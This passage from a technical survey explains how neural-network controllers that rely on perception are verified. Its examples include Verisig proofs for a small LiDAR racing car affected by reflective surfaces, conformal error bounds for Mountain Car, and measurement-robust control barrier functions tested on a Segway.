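where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. At full lock the car therefore follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 metres, so it has to begin a turn well before the corner.

The LiDAR sends out up to 1,081 rays over 270 degrees. Each ray returns the distance to the first thing it hits, or 5 metres if it hits nothing within that range. For a flat wall, geometry gives the reading:

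distance = d / cos(α)

where d is the car's distance from the wall and α is the angle between the ray and a line at right angles to the wall. Near a corner a ray can reach any of four walls, so the model contains four such formulas and chooses among them by the ray's direction.

This formula makes a proof hard in two ways. If the software knows the car's position only approximately, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the software has to follow both cases. The reading from a ray almost parallel to a wall is also very sensitive to the car's heading. For a car 0.75 metres from the wall, a ray at 80 degrees reads 4.32 metres and a ray at 81 degrees reads 4.79, so an uncertainty of one degree in the heading makes the reading uncertain by 47 centimetres.

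### What Verisig proved

The controllers are networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each. They turn 21 evenly spaced rays directly into a steering angle, with no separate state estimate. The researchers trained them in simulation by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. Each step without a crash earned 10 points and a crash lost 100. Outside the turns, a penalty of 0.05 times the squared steering angle encouraged smooth driving, which is easier to verify. The researchers trained three controllers for each combination of network size and algorithm (DDPG or its more stable successor, TD3), 12 in all.

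The verification tool, Verisig, rewrites a network as a hybrid system, which switches between sets of equations. This works for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which is the solution of a simple differential equation. Verisig then joins the network to the equations for the car and the LiDAR, and a second tool, Flow*, computes the reachable set of the combined system. Flow* represents this set with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds their error. The researchers could not express the LiDAR model in any of the other tools available at the time.

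The property is that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during the first seven seconds, or 70 steering commands. That is enough time for the car to reach top speed, take the first turn and drive roughly to the middle of the next hallway.

To keep the approximation error small, the researchers cut the starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each separately. Where that failed, they tried 0.2 centimetres, then 0.1, and gave up after ten hours on the narrowest slices. They completed the proof for 10 of the 12 controllers. Slices took between about one and six hours on average.

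The method reached its limit at about 40 rays. For a network that read 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers stopped the other two after 24 hours. No proof with 61 rays finished. A full scan has 1,081 rays, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of rays because each ray could hit any of several walls. The network took only 5% to 20% of the computing time, and modeling the car's motion and the LiDAR took the rest.

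### In the hallway

Before driving the car, the researchers checked the LiDAR formula with the car standing still in a known position. More than 90% of the readings were within 5 centimetres of the prediction, excluding rays that had bounced off a reflective surface.

They then ran each controller in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. Each run lasted seven seconds and counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This is a weaker standard than the theorem's, which is a gap of 0.3 metres.

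| Controller (neurons per layer) | Slice width in the proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 64, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG 64, no. 3 | no proof | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG 128, no. 3 | no proof | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
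| TD3 64, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 64, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 128, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The proven controllers still crashed in 10 of their 100 runs, although their theorem rules out crashes. The researchers attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults they could not eliminate.

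In the unmodified hallway, 72 of the 120 runs were safe, and a completed proof did not predict a safe run. One of the two controllers without a proof drove safely in 8 of its 10 runs, more often than four of the proven controllers. The training algorithm mattered more. Five of the six TD3 controllers were safe in 9 of 10 runs, but with only ten runs each, a score of 9 is compatible with a true safety rate as low as about 61%.

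Controllers that were harder to verify tended to have fewer safe runs. A controller that needs narrow slices reacts strongly to small changes in its starting position, and the researchers suggest that it also tolerates disturbed inputs less well. The three controllers that needed 0.2-centimetre slices averaged 4 safe runs out of 10, while the seven that needed only 0.5-centimetre slices averaged 7.4. The second small DDPG controller is a clear exception.

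The tables in the preprint, *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), differ slightly from those in the published version. They list only seven completed 21-ray proofs, two of them for DDPG controllers, which had 0 and 2 safe runs. They also list 9 safe runs for the second large TD3 controller, compared with 5 in the published version.

### The assumption that failed

The mathematics was correct, but the LiDAR formula assumes that every ray returns from the wall it hits. When a ray strikes a shiny surface such as metal at certain angles, it bounces away, and the scanner registers nothing in that direction. A wall one metre away then reads as 5 metres away, and the controller receives a scan with an opening where the wall is.

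The researchers tested this explanation in simulation by dropping five rays at random around the turn. The first small DDPG controller was then safe in 24% of runs and the second large one in 51%, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. This ranking roughly matches the one from the trials.

Assuming a small limit on the sensor error would not have helped, because a reading can be wrong by several metres. For errors that large, the Lipschitz bound from the background section is too loose to be useful. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) analyses the same car with uniform random noise on each of the 21 rays, which is much milder than losing a ray.

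Ivanov and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the controllers on faulty scans, with varied starting conditions and added measurement noise, but could not produce a robust controller with the algorithms they used. They left this as an open problem.

### A model of the failing rays

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, kept the controllers and changed what reaches them. They split the sensor into two parts. The first is the old geometric formula, which gives the ideal scan for any position and heading. The second is a learned noise model, which turns the ideal scan into the scan that the real hallway would produce. A denoiser then tries to undo the damage:

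car's pose → ideal scan → noise model → denoiser → controller → steering

On the real car, the LiDAR replaces the first two steps. The noise model serves only to represent the hallway in the proof.

The researchers call noise benign if it changes gradually from one position to the next and adversarial if it jumps, although no attacker is involved. Camera blur, which the study treats in a separate example, is benign, and missing LiDAR rays are adversarial. The distinction matters because a neural network that generates readings is a continuous function. If a ray reads 1 metre in one position and 5 metres a few centimetres further on, the network must output 2, 3 and 4 metres at positions in between. The real LiDAR never reports those values, but the proof would have to cover them.

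So the noise model is a classifier that predicts which of the 21 rays fail, given the car's pose and the ideal scan. A failed ray gets the maximum reading, and every other ray keeps its ideal value.

The training data came from 115 runs recorded in the 2020 trials, about ten for each controller. The recordings contained only LiDAR scans, so the researchers had to estimate the car's position and heading at each moment. They used a particle filter, which tracks many guesses and keeps those that agree best with the scans. They then compared each real scan with the ideal scan for the estimated pose and labelled a ray as failed if its two readings differed by more than a threshold. Because working rays outnumbered failed ones, they weighted errors on failed rays four times as heavily in training.

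The denoiser is a much smaller network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. It was trained on the same recordings to turn each real scan into the ideal scan for the estimated pose.

### Why scan distance was the wrong measure

Waite and colleagues argue that measuring how far the noise model's scans are from real ones can be a misleading test of the model. Suppose the seventh ray fails on the real car, but the model makes the eighth fail instead. Two of the 21 readings are then wrong by metres, yet the car may steer in exactly the same way. In other situations, a single wrong ray can change the steering completely even though the other 20 readings are perfect.

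They therefore measured how the errors affected the car. The control error compares the steering angles a controller chooses for the real scan and for the modelled scan of the same moment. The crash count compares how often the simulated car crashes under the noise model with how often the real car crashed. They ran these tests without the denoiser because the real crashes happened without one. They tried five sizes of noise model.

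| Noise model (layers × neurons) | Scans with every ray right | Control error | Average gap between simulated and real rates of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 61% | 3,700 | 14.2 points |
| 4 × 100 | 77% | 2,312 | 15.4 points |
| 5 × 100 | 87% | 1,485 | 14.7 points |
| 6 × 100 | 98% | 774 | 13.9 points |
| 6 × 200 | 100% | 594 | 14.5 points |

The last column averages the study's figures over all 12 controllers. The larger models reproduce the recorded scans much better, and the control error falls to a sixth, but the simulated crash rates are no closer to the real ones. Part of the gap is due to chance, since each real rate is based on only ten runs and can easily be off by 10 percentage points or more.

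Some of the gap between the simulated and real results is not due to chance. The second large DDPG controller was safe in 4 of 10 real runs, but in 84% to 89% of simulated runs under every noise model. For one large TD3 controller, the study uses the preprint's figure of 9 safe runs. With the published figure of 5, the simulation is too optimistic there as well. Waite and colleagues call the crash counts very close, which is fair for most of the controllers, and say the simulated crashes look much like the real ones.

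The control error is small on average, but at some moments the steering computed from the modelled scan differs from the steering computed from the real scan by 30 degrees, the full range from hard left to hard right.

### The new proof

For the proof, the researchers used the noise model with five layers of 100 neurons, the denoiser, and the second small TD3 controller. They chose this noise model because it was the largest that Verisig could handle. The two most accurate noise models were too large.

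The car starts in the same 20-centimetre range, 9 metres from the wall ahead. The property requires the car not to crash and, after 70 steps, to have taken the right turn and be at least 2.5 metres from the left wall of the second hallway. The recorded data ends at about that point.

The researchers first divided the range into intervals 0.025 millimetres wide, and divided an interval further if it took more than 24 hours to verify. This produced 8,236 intervals, and Verisig proved the property for every one. On average, an interval took three hours to verify and split into 6.9 cases, partly because a small difference in position can change which rays the classifier marks as failed.

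These computations would take about 2.8 years if run one after another. The 2020 proof for the same controller needed 40 slices and would have taken under four days run the same way, though on a different machine. The denoiser is tiny, so most of the extra time probably comes from the noise model and the cases it creates.

### What the new proof covers

The controller's old proof covers only ideal scans, and the denoiser's output is only approximately ideal. Waite and colleagues proved the whole chain again from the start instead of bounding the remaining error and combining that bound with the old proof. A different controller, denoiser or hallway would need a new proof.

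Other proofs are easier to reuse. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) prove that a simulated car in a crosswind never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per time unit and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The sensor's limit is part of the theorem, so anyone who adds a front end knows what to check. The proof depends on the network only through one inequality on its output, so a new network requires rechecking only that inequality. The theorem holds for all time, whereas automated tools like Verisig usually verify behavior only up to a fixed time horizon. A mirror-like surface would break the 0.25 limit too, but the reader could see that the theorem no longer applied.

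The racing car's new theorem covers the hallway only as the classifier describes it, with a single pattern of failed rays for each pose. If someone props open a metal door and a different ray fails, the theorem no longer applies. It also does not cover the errors of up to 5 centimetres in ordinary readings, because working rays keep their exact ideal values in the model. The modelled car starts with a heading of exactly zero, which nobody placing a real car by hand can guarantee.

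The proof does not apply to better conditions either. If someone covers the reflective surfaces again, the rays that the classifier marks as failed will work, and the denoiser will receive scans outside the proof's assumptions. The denoiser would probably still work, since its training data included many good scans.

The researchers trained the classifier on all 115 runs, so its 87% score is on its own training data, and it is hard to tell how well it describes the hallway. They argue that the simulated crash counts serve as a kind of test because the simulated car strays from the recorded paths, but the real crash rates in that comparison come from the same 115 runs. The labels are also uncertain, because the particle filter that supplied the car's positions used the ideal LiDAR formula, which fails near reflective surfaces.

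The result is also less dramatic than the crashes that prompted it, because the controller chosen for the proof rarely crashed. Without a denoiser, the second small TD3 controller had been safe in 9 of 10 runs in the unmodified hallway and in 92% of simulated runs under the chosen noise model. The proof shows that the denoiser removes the modelled crashes from the whole verified range, which is a real gain. But Waite and colleagues proved nothing about a repaired version of the DDPG controllers that crashed in every run. They also describe all 12 controllers as already verified, although the 2020 table lists two without a completed proof.

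The study reports no physical run of the verified combination and lists that experiment as future work. It also gives no figures for the denoiser's own error.

### Newer work on small racing cars

Two years after Waite and colleagues posted their December 2023 paper, the same group returned to the car in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025). A network and a particle filter estimate the car's heading and distance from a reference path, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the combined error. The researchers put a statistical limit on the estimator's error, instead of modelling the noise, and gave that limit to Verisig. The resulting proof shows, with 95% confidence, that the car stays about 20 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps. It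 covers a starting area of 0.2 by 1 metre instead of a line, but the LiDAR scans were simulated, and the proof concerns a different controller from those that crashed.

Another approach leaves the scans alone and blends the commands of two controllers. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, run two ordinary controllers in a simulator for the same kind of car. One follows a planned racing line and the other steers towards open space in the LiDAR scan. A small learned network sets a weight between 0 and 1, and the car carries out the weighted average of the two commands. The tests add noise, delays, lost scans and false short readings without changing either controller. A separate check stops the car if something appears too close or the data is too old.

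A false short reading makes that check stop the car unnecessarily, which is usually harmless. But a reflected ray makes a wall seem further away, so the check may not react when it should. The study tests the system in simulation and does not prove it safe.

Physical tests do not always use the car's own scanner. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), researchers tested a learned safety filter, which corrects a controller's commands when they would lead to danger, on a physical model car and a track it had not seen. The onboard LiDAR updated only seven times a second, and the position estimate based on it drifted badly at higher speeds. The researchers used the LiDAR to map the track on a slow first lap. For the fast laps, they took the car's position from a motion-capture system, in which cameras around the room track the car.

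## Mountain car: bounding the perception error with statistics

The proof for the racing car and its denoiser holds only for one learned model of one hallway. The same group later used statistical error bounds with Verisig, which require no model of the sensor. Their main test case for these bounds is Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning benchmark. The group has analysed the same Mountain Car controller with a simulated camera, both with and without a model of the images, so the two methods are easy to compare.

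### The car and its original proof

A car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its state consists of a position p between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. The controller sets a thrust u between −1 and 1:

next p = p + v

next v = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

On the steepest part of the hill, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step, while the engine can add only 0.0015. The car therefore has to climb the opposite hill first and gain speed on the way down. Each step subtracts 0.1u² from the reward, and reaching the goal at p = 0.45 adds 100. By convention, a controller solves the task if its total reward averages at least 90 over 100 trials.

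*Verisig* (2018), the paper that introduced the verification tool, proved a bound for every start in a range instead of reporting this average. The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons that receives the exact position and velocity. Verisig proved a reward of at least 90 within 112 steps for starting positions from −0.59 to −0.40, which were divided into 12 intervals. This took about three hours in total. Verisig could not prove the property between −0.60 and −0.59 because it is false at −0.60, where the car scores only 88 in simulation.

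### A learned camera inside the proof

Waite and colleagues kept this controller in 2023 but replaced the exact position with an estimate from an image. The velocity stayed exact, because a single image does not show speed. Verisig needs equations for everything in the loop, so the researchers trained networks to imitate the camera. One, with layers of 50 and 100 neurons, draws a greyscale image of 20 by 30 pixels for any position. Another, with 50 neurons, changes the contrast, and a third, also with 50, adds blur by overlaying fainter copies of the scene with the car shifted to the left and right. The front end, a network with three layers of 20 neurons, turns the image back into a position:

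position → image → blur or contrast → estimated position → thrust

The researchers trained the networks on 82,000 images. They then divided the starting positions and corruption strengths into small intervals and verified each one separately.

| Corruption | Starting positions | Intervals | Average time per interval | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, factor 0.3 to 2 | −0.59 to −0.40 | 816 | 13.4 hours | 1.3 years |
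| Blur, shift of up to 0.3 | −0.59 to −0.40 | 2,057 | 17.4 hours | 4.1 years |
| Both, contrast 0.5 to 2, blur up to 0.15 | −0.55 to −0.40 | 1,272 | 17.1 hours | 2.5 years |

Verisig proved for every interval that the car reaches the goal with a reward of at least 90. The last column shows how long it would take to verify the intervals one after another; the researchers verified them in parallel. The networks account for about half of the time.

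The theorem covers the images that the networks generate, which differ slightly from the simulator's. Waite and colleagues ran the estimator on both kinds of image in 2,000 test runs, and the two position estimates never differed by more than 0.09, or 5% of the position range. They judged this accurate enough for the proof to be meaningful but did not include the difference in the proof. The difference may not be harmless, because 0.09 is almost half the width of the verified starting range. Waite and colleagues suggested turning such measurements into a statistical bound and adding it to the verification.

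### The quantile rule

The later method leaves the images out of the model. It treats the front end's output as the true position plus an error e, and the software computes the reachable set for every error up to a limit. Nobody can guarantee a limit on the error of a neural network that interprets images, so the method uses conformal prediction to derive a limit from sample runs.

Suppose someone drives nine runs and notes the largest estimation error in each. In order of size, the errors are

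0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.11, 0.20

The aim is a limit that has at least an 80% probability of holding for the next run's error. The rule is to sort the errors from smallest to largest, add one to the number of runs, multiply by 0.8, round up, and take the error in that place. With nine runs, 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 0.11. If the tenth run is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined list. It exceeds 0.11 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

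This argument assumes nothing about the network or how the errors are distributed. It requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities, and that there are enough of them. A 95% limit requires at least 19 runs. With only nine, the rule would call for the tenth value in a list of nine, so it would set no finite limit.

### Why each run counts only once

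A run of 90 steps yields 90 errors, but they are not independent. The car moves only a little between steps, so an estimator that misreads one image will probably misread the next, nearly identical one. A thousand errors from 11 runs therefore contain much less information than a thousand errors from a thousand runs, and the counting argument fails.

One remedy is to collect many complete runs and calculate a separate limit for each step, using one error per run. All the limits must hold together, so if the whole run may fail with a probability of 5%, split equally among 90 steps, each limit must hold with a probability of 99.94%. This takes at least 1,799 runs, and with exactly that many, each step's limit is the largest error at that step in any run.

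Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid splitting the 5% by giving each run a single score:

score = the largest of a₁e₁, a₂e₂, …, a_T e_T

Here e₁ to e_T are the errors at the T steps, and a₁ to a_T are weights. If the quantile rule limits the score to C, the errors at all steps t are simultaneously at most C/a_t. The weights come from an optimisation on a separate set of runs, which tends to give steps with large errors small weights and thus wider limits. The method suits forecasts, such as a pedestrian's future path, where errors usually grow with time.

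### Limits that depend on the state

A front end's errors often depend more on the system's state than on how long it has been running. Geng and colleagues mention cameras that blur at high speed and LiDAR rays that reflect only at certain angles. In Mountain Car, blurred images cause large errors only in some parts of the valley, and cars with different starting points reach those parts at different times. An error bound that depends on time must be wide at every step when any car might be in a difficult part, which makes it too wide for the cars elsewhere. A bound that depends on position is wide only in the difficult parts.

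*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions. A run's score for a region is its largest error there, and the quantile rule turns the scores into a limit for that region. The permitted 5% has to cover all the regions together, so with seven regions and equal shares, each limit must hold in 99.3% of runs. If 1,500 runs pass through a region, its limit is the tenth-largest score. Dividing the 5% among 90 steps would leave a much smaller share for each limit.

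A genetic algorithm chooses the borders between regions. It keeps the better half of 1,000 candidate sets of borders, combines and randomly changes them, and repeats this 100 times. A candidate's score is the sum of the limits over all recorded states, with more weight for regions that the car visits often. Each step is also weighted by 0.9 to the power of its number, so step 20 counts about an eighth as much as the start. Early errors count more because excess width in the reachable set carries over into every later step. The search uses 500 runs, and a different set of 1,500 runs determines the limits. If the same runs served both purposes, the borders would fit their particular errors and the limits would be too small for new runs.

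In the 2025 experiments, the widest reachable set was 0.520 wide with five regions of equal width and 0.163 wide with five optimised regions. With the time-based method it was 0.225 wide.

### Merging branches

Using regions tightens the error limits but makes the reachability computation harder. When a reachable set crosses a border, different error limits apply to its two parts, and the software has to follow each part as a separate branch. Branches can split again at the next step, so their number can grow exponentially.

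Many branches overlap, so Geng and colleagues merge them. If there are more branches than a chosen maximum, the software groups those whose centres are close together and replaces each group with a single set that encloses it. It also drops any branch that lies entirely inside another. The proof is still valid because the remaining sets contain every state in the original branches, but they also contain states the system cannot reach.

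### Results for the mountain car

The December 2025 study uses the controller from the original proof with a larger front end, a convolutional network that reads 400-by-600-pixel images. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 images with varying contrast but no blur. They then blurred the images and recorded 4,000 runs with the network in the loop, using half to compute the limits and half to test them. The table compares reachable sets over 90 steps at 95% confidence. The position-based rows divide the 5% equally among the regions.

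| Error limits | Sum of the set widths | Widest set | Computing time | Test runs within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position, 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| By position, 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| By position, 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By time, best of four versions | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the sets are 21% smaller in total than with the best time-based limits, but the computation takes five times as long. With two or three regions, the sets are larger than with those limits. Letting the algorithm divide the 5% unequally makes little difference.

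These results do not replace the original proof, because the study reports the width of the reachable sets, not whether the car reaches the goal with a reward of 90. Its horizon is also only 90 steps, while the original proof allowed 112. The velocity is still exact.

The verification also covers a narrower range of starting positions than the calibration. The calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but the December study reports verifying 200 slices, each 0.0001 wide, which together cover only a fifth of that range. The earlier 2025 paper gives the same number of slices and states the range as −0.51 to −0.49. The 5% of runs that may break the limits is an average over all starting positions, so the share could be higher in the verified fifth. If all of those runs began there, a quarter of the runs from that fifth would break the limits.

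### Results for the racing car

The second test is the simulated LiDAR car from the previous section, which always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues describe its controller as PID (proportional-integral-derivative), although it uses only the sign of the estimated error. When the possible estimates include both signs, the software must follow both steering commands, which causes most of the branching.

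The researchers divided the track into up to nine regions by position, using 1,000 runs to choose the borders and another 1,000 to set the error limits. At 95% confidence, the smallest total area of the reachable sets over 50 steps was 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based version. The proven distance from the walls was 20.95 centimetres, compared with at most 19.99 for the time-based versions. The researchers describe their reachable sets as significantly smaller in both case studies, but here the area differs by about half a percent.

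The region-based limits have some room for improvement. They held in 97.5% of the test runs, more than necessary, because dividing the 5% among regions is cautious. The time-based limits held in 94.6%.

Merging branches made the computation practical. With at most 25 branches per step, it took 49 hours, but the proven distance from the walls fell to 9 centimetres. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and the proven distance was the full 20.95 centimetres. Raising the maximum to 500 tripled the time without increasing the distance, because the car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before there are many branches.

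This is a safety result, unlike the mountain-car tables, because it shows that the car does not hit a wall. The distance is smaller than the 30 centimetres in the 2020 proof, which assumed ideal scans.

### An error limit from smoothness

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, had already obtained an error limit that involves no probability. They consider a plant with known linear dynamics and a front end that learns to read the position from an image. Their main assumption is that the front end's error changes gradually from one state to the next. If the error at a training point is at most R₀, then at a distance d from that point it is at most

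R₀ + S × d

where S is the steepest rate at which the error changes. The researchers estimate S by collecting additional images densely around each training point, taking the steepest change they observe and adding a margin. Halving the spacing of these images doubles their number for each state variable, so the method becomes expensive for plants with many variables.

The limit is useful only while the system stays close to its training data, and the system stays close only while the error is small. To break this circle, the researchers also limit the effect of errors on the motion:

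d ≤ D + Φ × e

Here D is how far the system would stray from the training data with perfect sensing, and Φ is the largest factor by which the closed loop can turn sensing errors into deviations. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

e ≤ (R₀ + S × D) / (1 − S × Φ)

This holds if S × Φ is less than 1 and the deviation stays within the distance for which S is valid. For example, with R₀ = 0.01, S = 0.2, D = 0.1 and Φ = 2, the error is at most 0.05 and the deviation at most 0.2. With Φ = 5 there is no limit, because each error could cause a deviation that produces an equally large error.

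The researchers therefore design the controller so that Φ is small enough. They prove that this condition is necessary for some systems, since a controller that violates it becomes unstable with some front end whose error has the permitted slope. In the driving simulator CARLA, they tested two front ends, a network trained on about 30,000 images and a method that matches each image to a stored map. Controllers designed with the condition kept the system close to the training data, while those designed without it, including a standard LQG controller, drove the system away from that data until the front end failed.

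Within its assumptions, this guarantee covers every run, even one unlike earlier runs. But it requires a smooth error. If a front end's output jumped when a LiDAR ray disappeared, S would be very large and the condition would be impossible to meet. Conformal prediction works for such a front end because it uses only the size of the errors. It also leaves the controller unchanged, whereas Dean and colleagues have to design a new one.

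### What the 95% covers

Geng and colleagues guarantee that a complete run stays within the error limits at every step with a probability of at least 95%. A run that breaks a limit does not necessarily crash, but the proof no longer applies to it. The chance of at least one such run grows with the number of runs, reaching 64% after 20 runs if each independently has a 5% chance of breaking a limit.

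The 95% is also an average over the sets of calibration runs that could have been collected. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that the true rate for a particular set varies around the target, and varies less for larger sets. For a single 95% limit based on 1,500 runs, the standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, so the time-based method's 94.2% in the mountain-car test is compatible with a valid guarantee.

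The most important condition is that future runs must be of the same kind as the calibration runs. The 2025 studies meet it better than an ordinary offline test in one respect, because the front end was controlling the car while the researchers measured its errors. The calibration data therefore already include the states that the front end's errors lead to, whereas the turbulent-flow estimator failed because its actions led the flow into unfamiliar states.

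The same condition means that changing the controller can invalidate the limits. Dean and colleagues warn that a new controller takes the system to different states, so the front end receives different images. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of robots, where the safety margins computed from the limits change the robots' behaviour and therefore the errors that the limits were meant to cover.

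Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* with a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Their calibration data did not come from the filtered system, so they could not establish the guarantee they wanted for each action. They propose recalibrating on new data collected with the filter in place, but have not yet studied whether this would establish the guarantee.

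The mountain car's front end had never trained on blurred images, but the limits were valid for blur because the calibration runs contained it. However, those runs contained only one strength of blur, which the earlier 2025 paper creates by shifting overlaid copies of the image by 0.005. The proof with learned images has a gap between drawn and real images, but it covers every shift up to 0.3.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the guaranteed probability falls by at most ρ if the new distribution is within a total-variation distance of ρ from the old one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The paper is about optimisation software, but the reasoning applies to any conformal limit. If one run in ten takes place in fog and the rest are like the calibration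 runs, ρ is at most 0.1 and the guarantee falls from 95% to 85% at worst. If every run takes place in fog, ρ can be close to 1, which leaves almost no guarantee.

A retrained denoiser also needs fresh calibration, even if its average error is lower, because it may make larger errors in some region than the old one did. The reachability computation may not need repeating, because it covers every error up to the limit in each region. If new runs with the new denoiser in the loop give limits no higher than the old ones in any region, the reachable sets remain valid at the same confidence. The 2023 proof includes the denoiser or estimator as one of its networks, so changing either one means verifying every interval again.

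## A Segway: building the perception error into the safety condition

A bound on the front end's error helps only if the safety argument uses it. For the mountain car, the bound went into a reachability computation that ran for days. Control barrier functions can include it in one inequality, which a computer can check before every action.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to every state. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

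rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant (the general theory also allows certain increasing functions of h). Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, so a state that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

For many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, and the condition becomes

F(x) + G(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0

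Here F(x) is the rate at which h changes if the controller does nothing, and G(x) is the effect of one unit of action on that rate. A safety filter can enforce this condition by replacing the controller's proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a survey of the method, describes a test on a Segway-type robot, which balances on two wheels. The filter had to keep the robot within 15 degrees of upright. When someone kicked the robot, it fell without the filter but stayed up with it.

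A simpler robot shows what happens when the state is uncertain. It drives towards a wall, its action u is its speed, and its position x must not exceed 2 metres. With h = 2 − x and α = 1, the condition is

u ≤ 2 − x

so the robot slows down as it approaches the limit and never passes it. Now suppose a camera always places the robot 0.4 metres further back than it is. The filter then allows speeds up to 2.4 − x, and the robot can creep on to 2.4 metres while its estimated position never exceeds 2.

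### Tightening the condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, start from a known limit ε on the distance between the estimate x̂ and the true state. The filter can evaluate its inequality only at x̂, so they calculate how much the left-hand side could differ at the true state. If F, G and αh have Lipschitz constants L_F, L_G and L_h, the three terms can differ by at most L_F × ε, L_G × ε × |u| and L_h × ε. The filter therefore demands that much in reserve:

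F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε × (L_F + L_h + L_G × |u|)

If the true state is within ε of the estimate, any action that meets this condition at the estimate also meets the original condition at the true state. When ε = 0, the two conditions are the same.

For the robot and the wall, F is zero and G is constant, so only L_h = 1 remains. The condition becomes u ≤ 2 − x̂ − 0.4, and the robot with the faulty camera stops at exactly 2 metres. In general, the term with |u| also penalises strong actions, because their effect is uncertain.

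The theorem also assumes that each state produces exactly one sensor reading, and that this reading contains enough information to determine the state. Random sensor noise and blocked views violate these assumptions. The front end must also work from the current reading alone, which excludes Kalman filters. Dean and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

### With and without the correction

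Dean and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated Segway. Their safe set limits how fast the Segway may tip, and the limit tightens as the Segway leans further. In one test, they subtracted 0.2 from every pitch angle reading. In the other, a fixed virtual camera filmed the Segway, and a regression model trained on 800 images estimated its position and pitch.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera. The Segway had to stop within 2 metres of its starting point while its driver asked for 1 metre per second. Because a Segway must lean back before it can brake, the filter also simulated a backup controller for one second ahead and allowed only actions from which the backup could still keep the machine safe. The error limit of 0.4 metres was chosen by comparing the camera with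 a motion-capture system. The filter solved its optimisation problem 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer.

| Test | Perception error | Standard filter | Tightened filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, constant pitch error | 0.2 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Simulation, learned camera estimate | At most 0.183 (standard run) and 0.201 (tightened run) | Unsafe | Safe |
| Simulation, constant position error | 0.4 m | Unsafe after 3 s | Safe |
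| Real Segway, stereo camera | Assumed to be at most 0.4 m | Unsafe after 6.7 s | Safe |

In every test with the standard filter, the estimated state stayed safe while the true state did not, or the error pushed the true state out of the safe region, as the faulty camera did with the robot and the wall.

These results illustrate the theorem but do not fully meet its conditions. In the learned-camera test, the error reached 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2. Both groups also estimated some Lipschitz constants as the steepest slope among sampled points, but the functions could be steeper between those points. The published comparisons show single runs, not success rates.

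### The price of the margin

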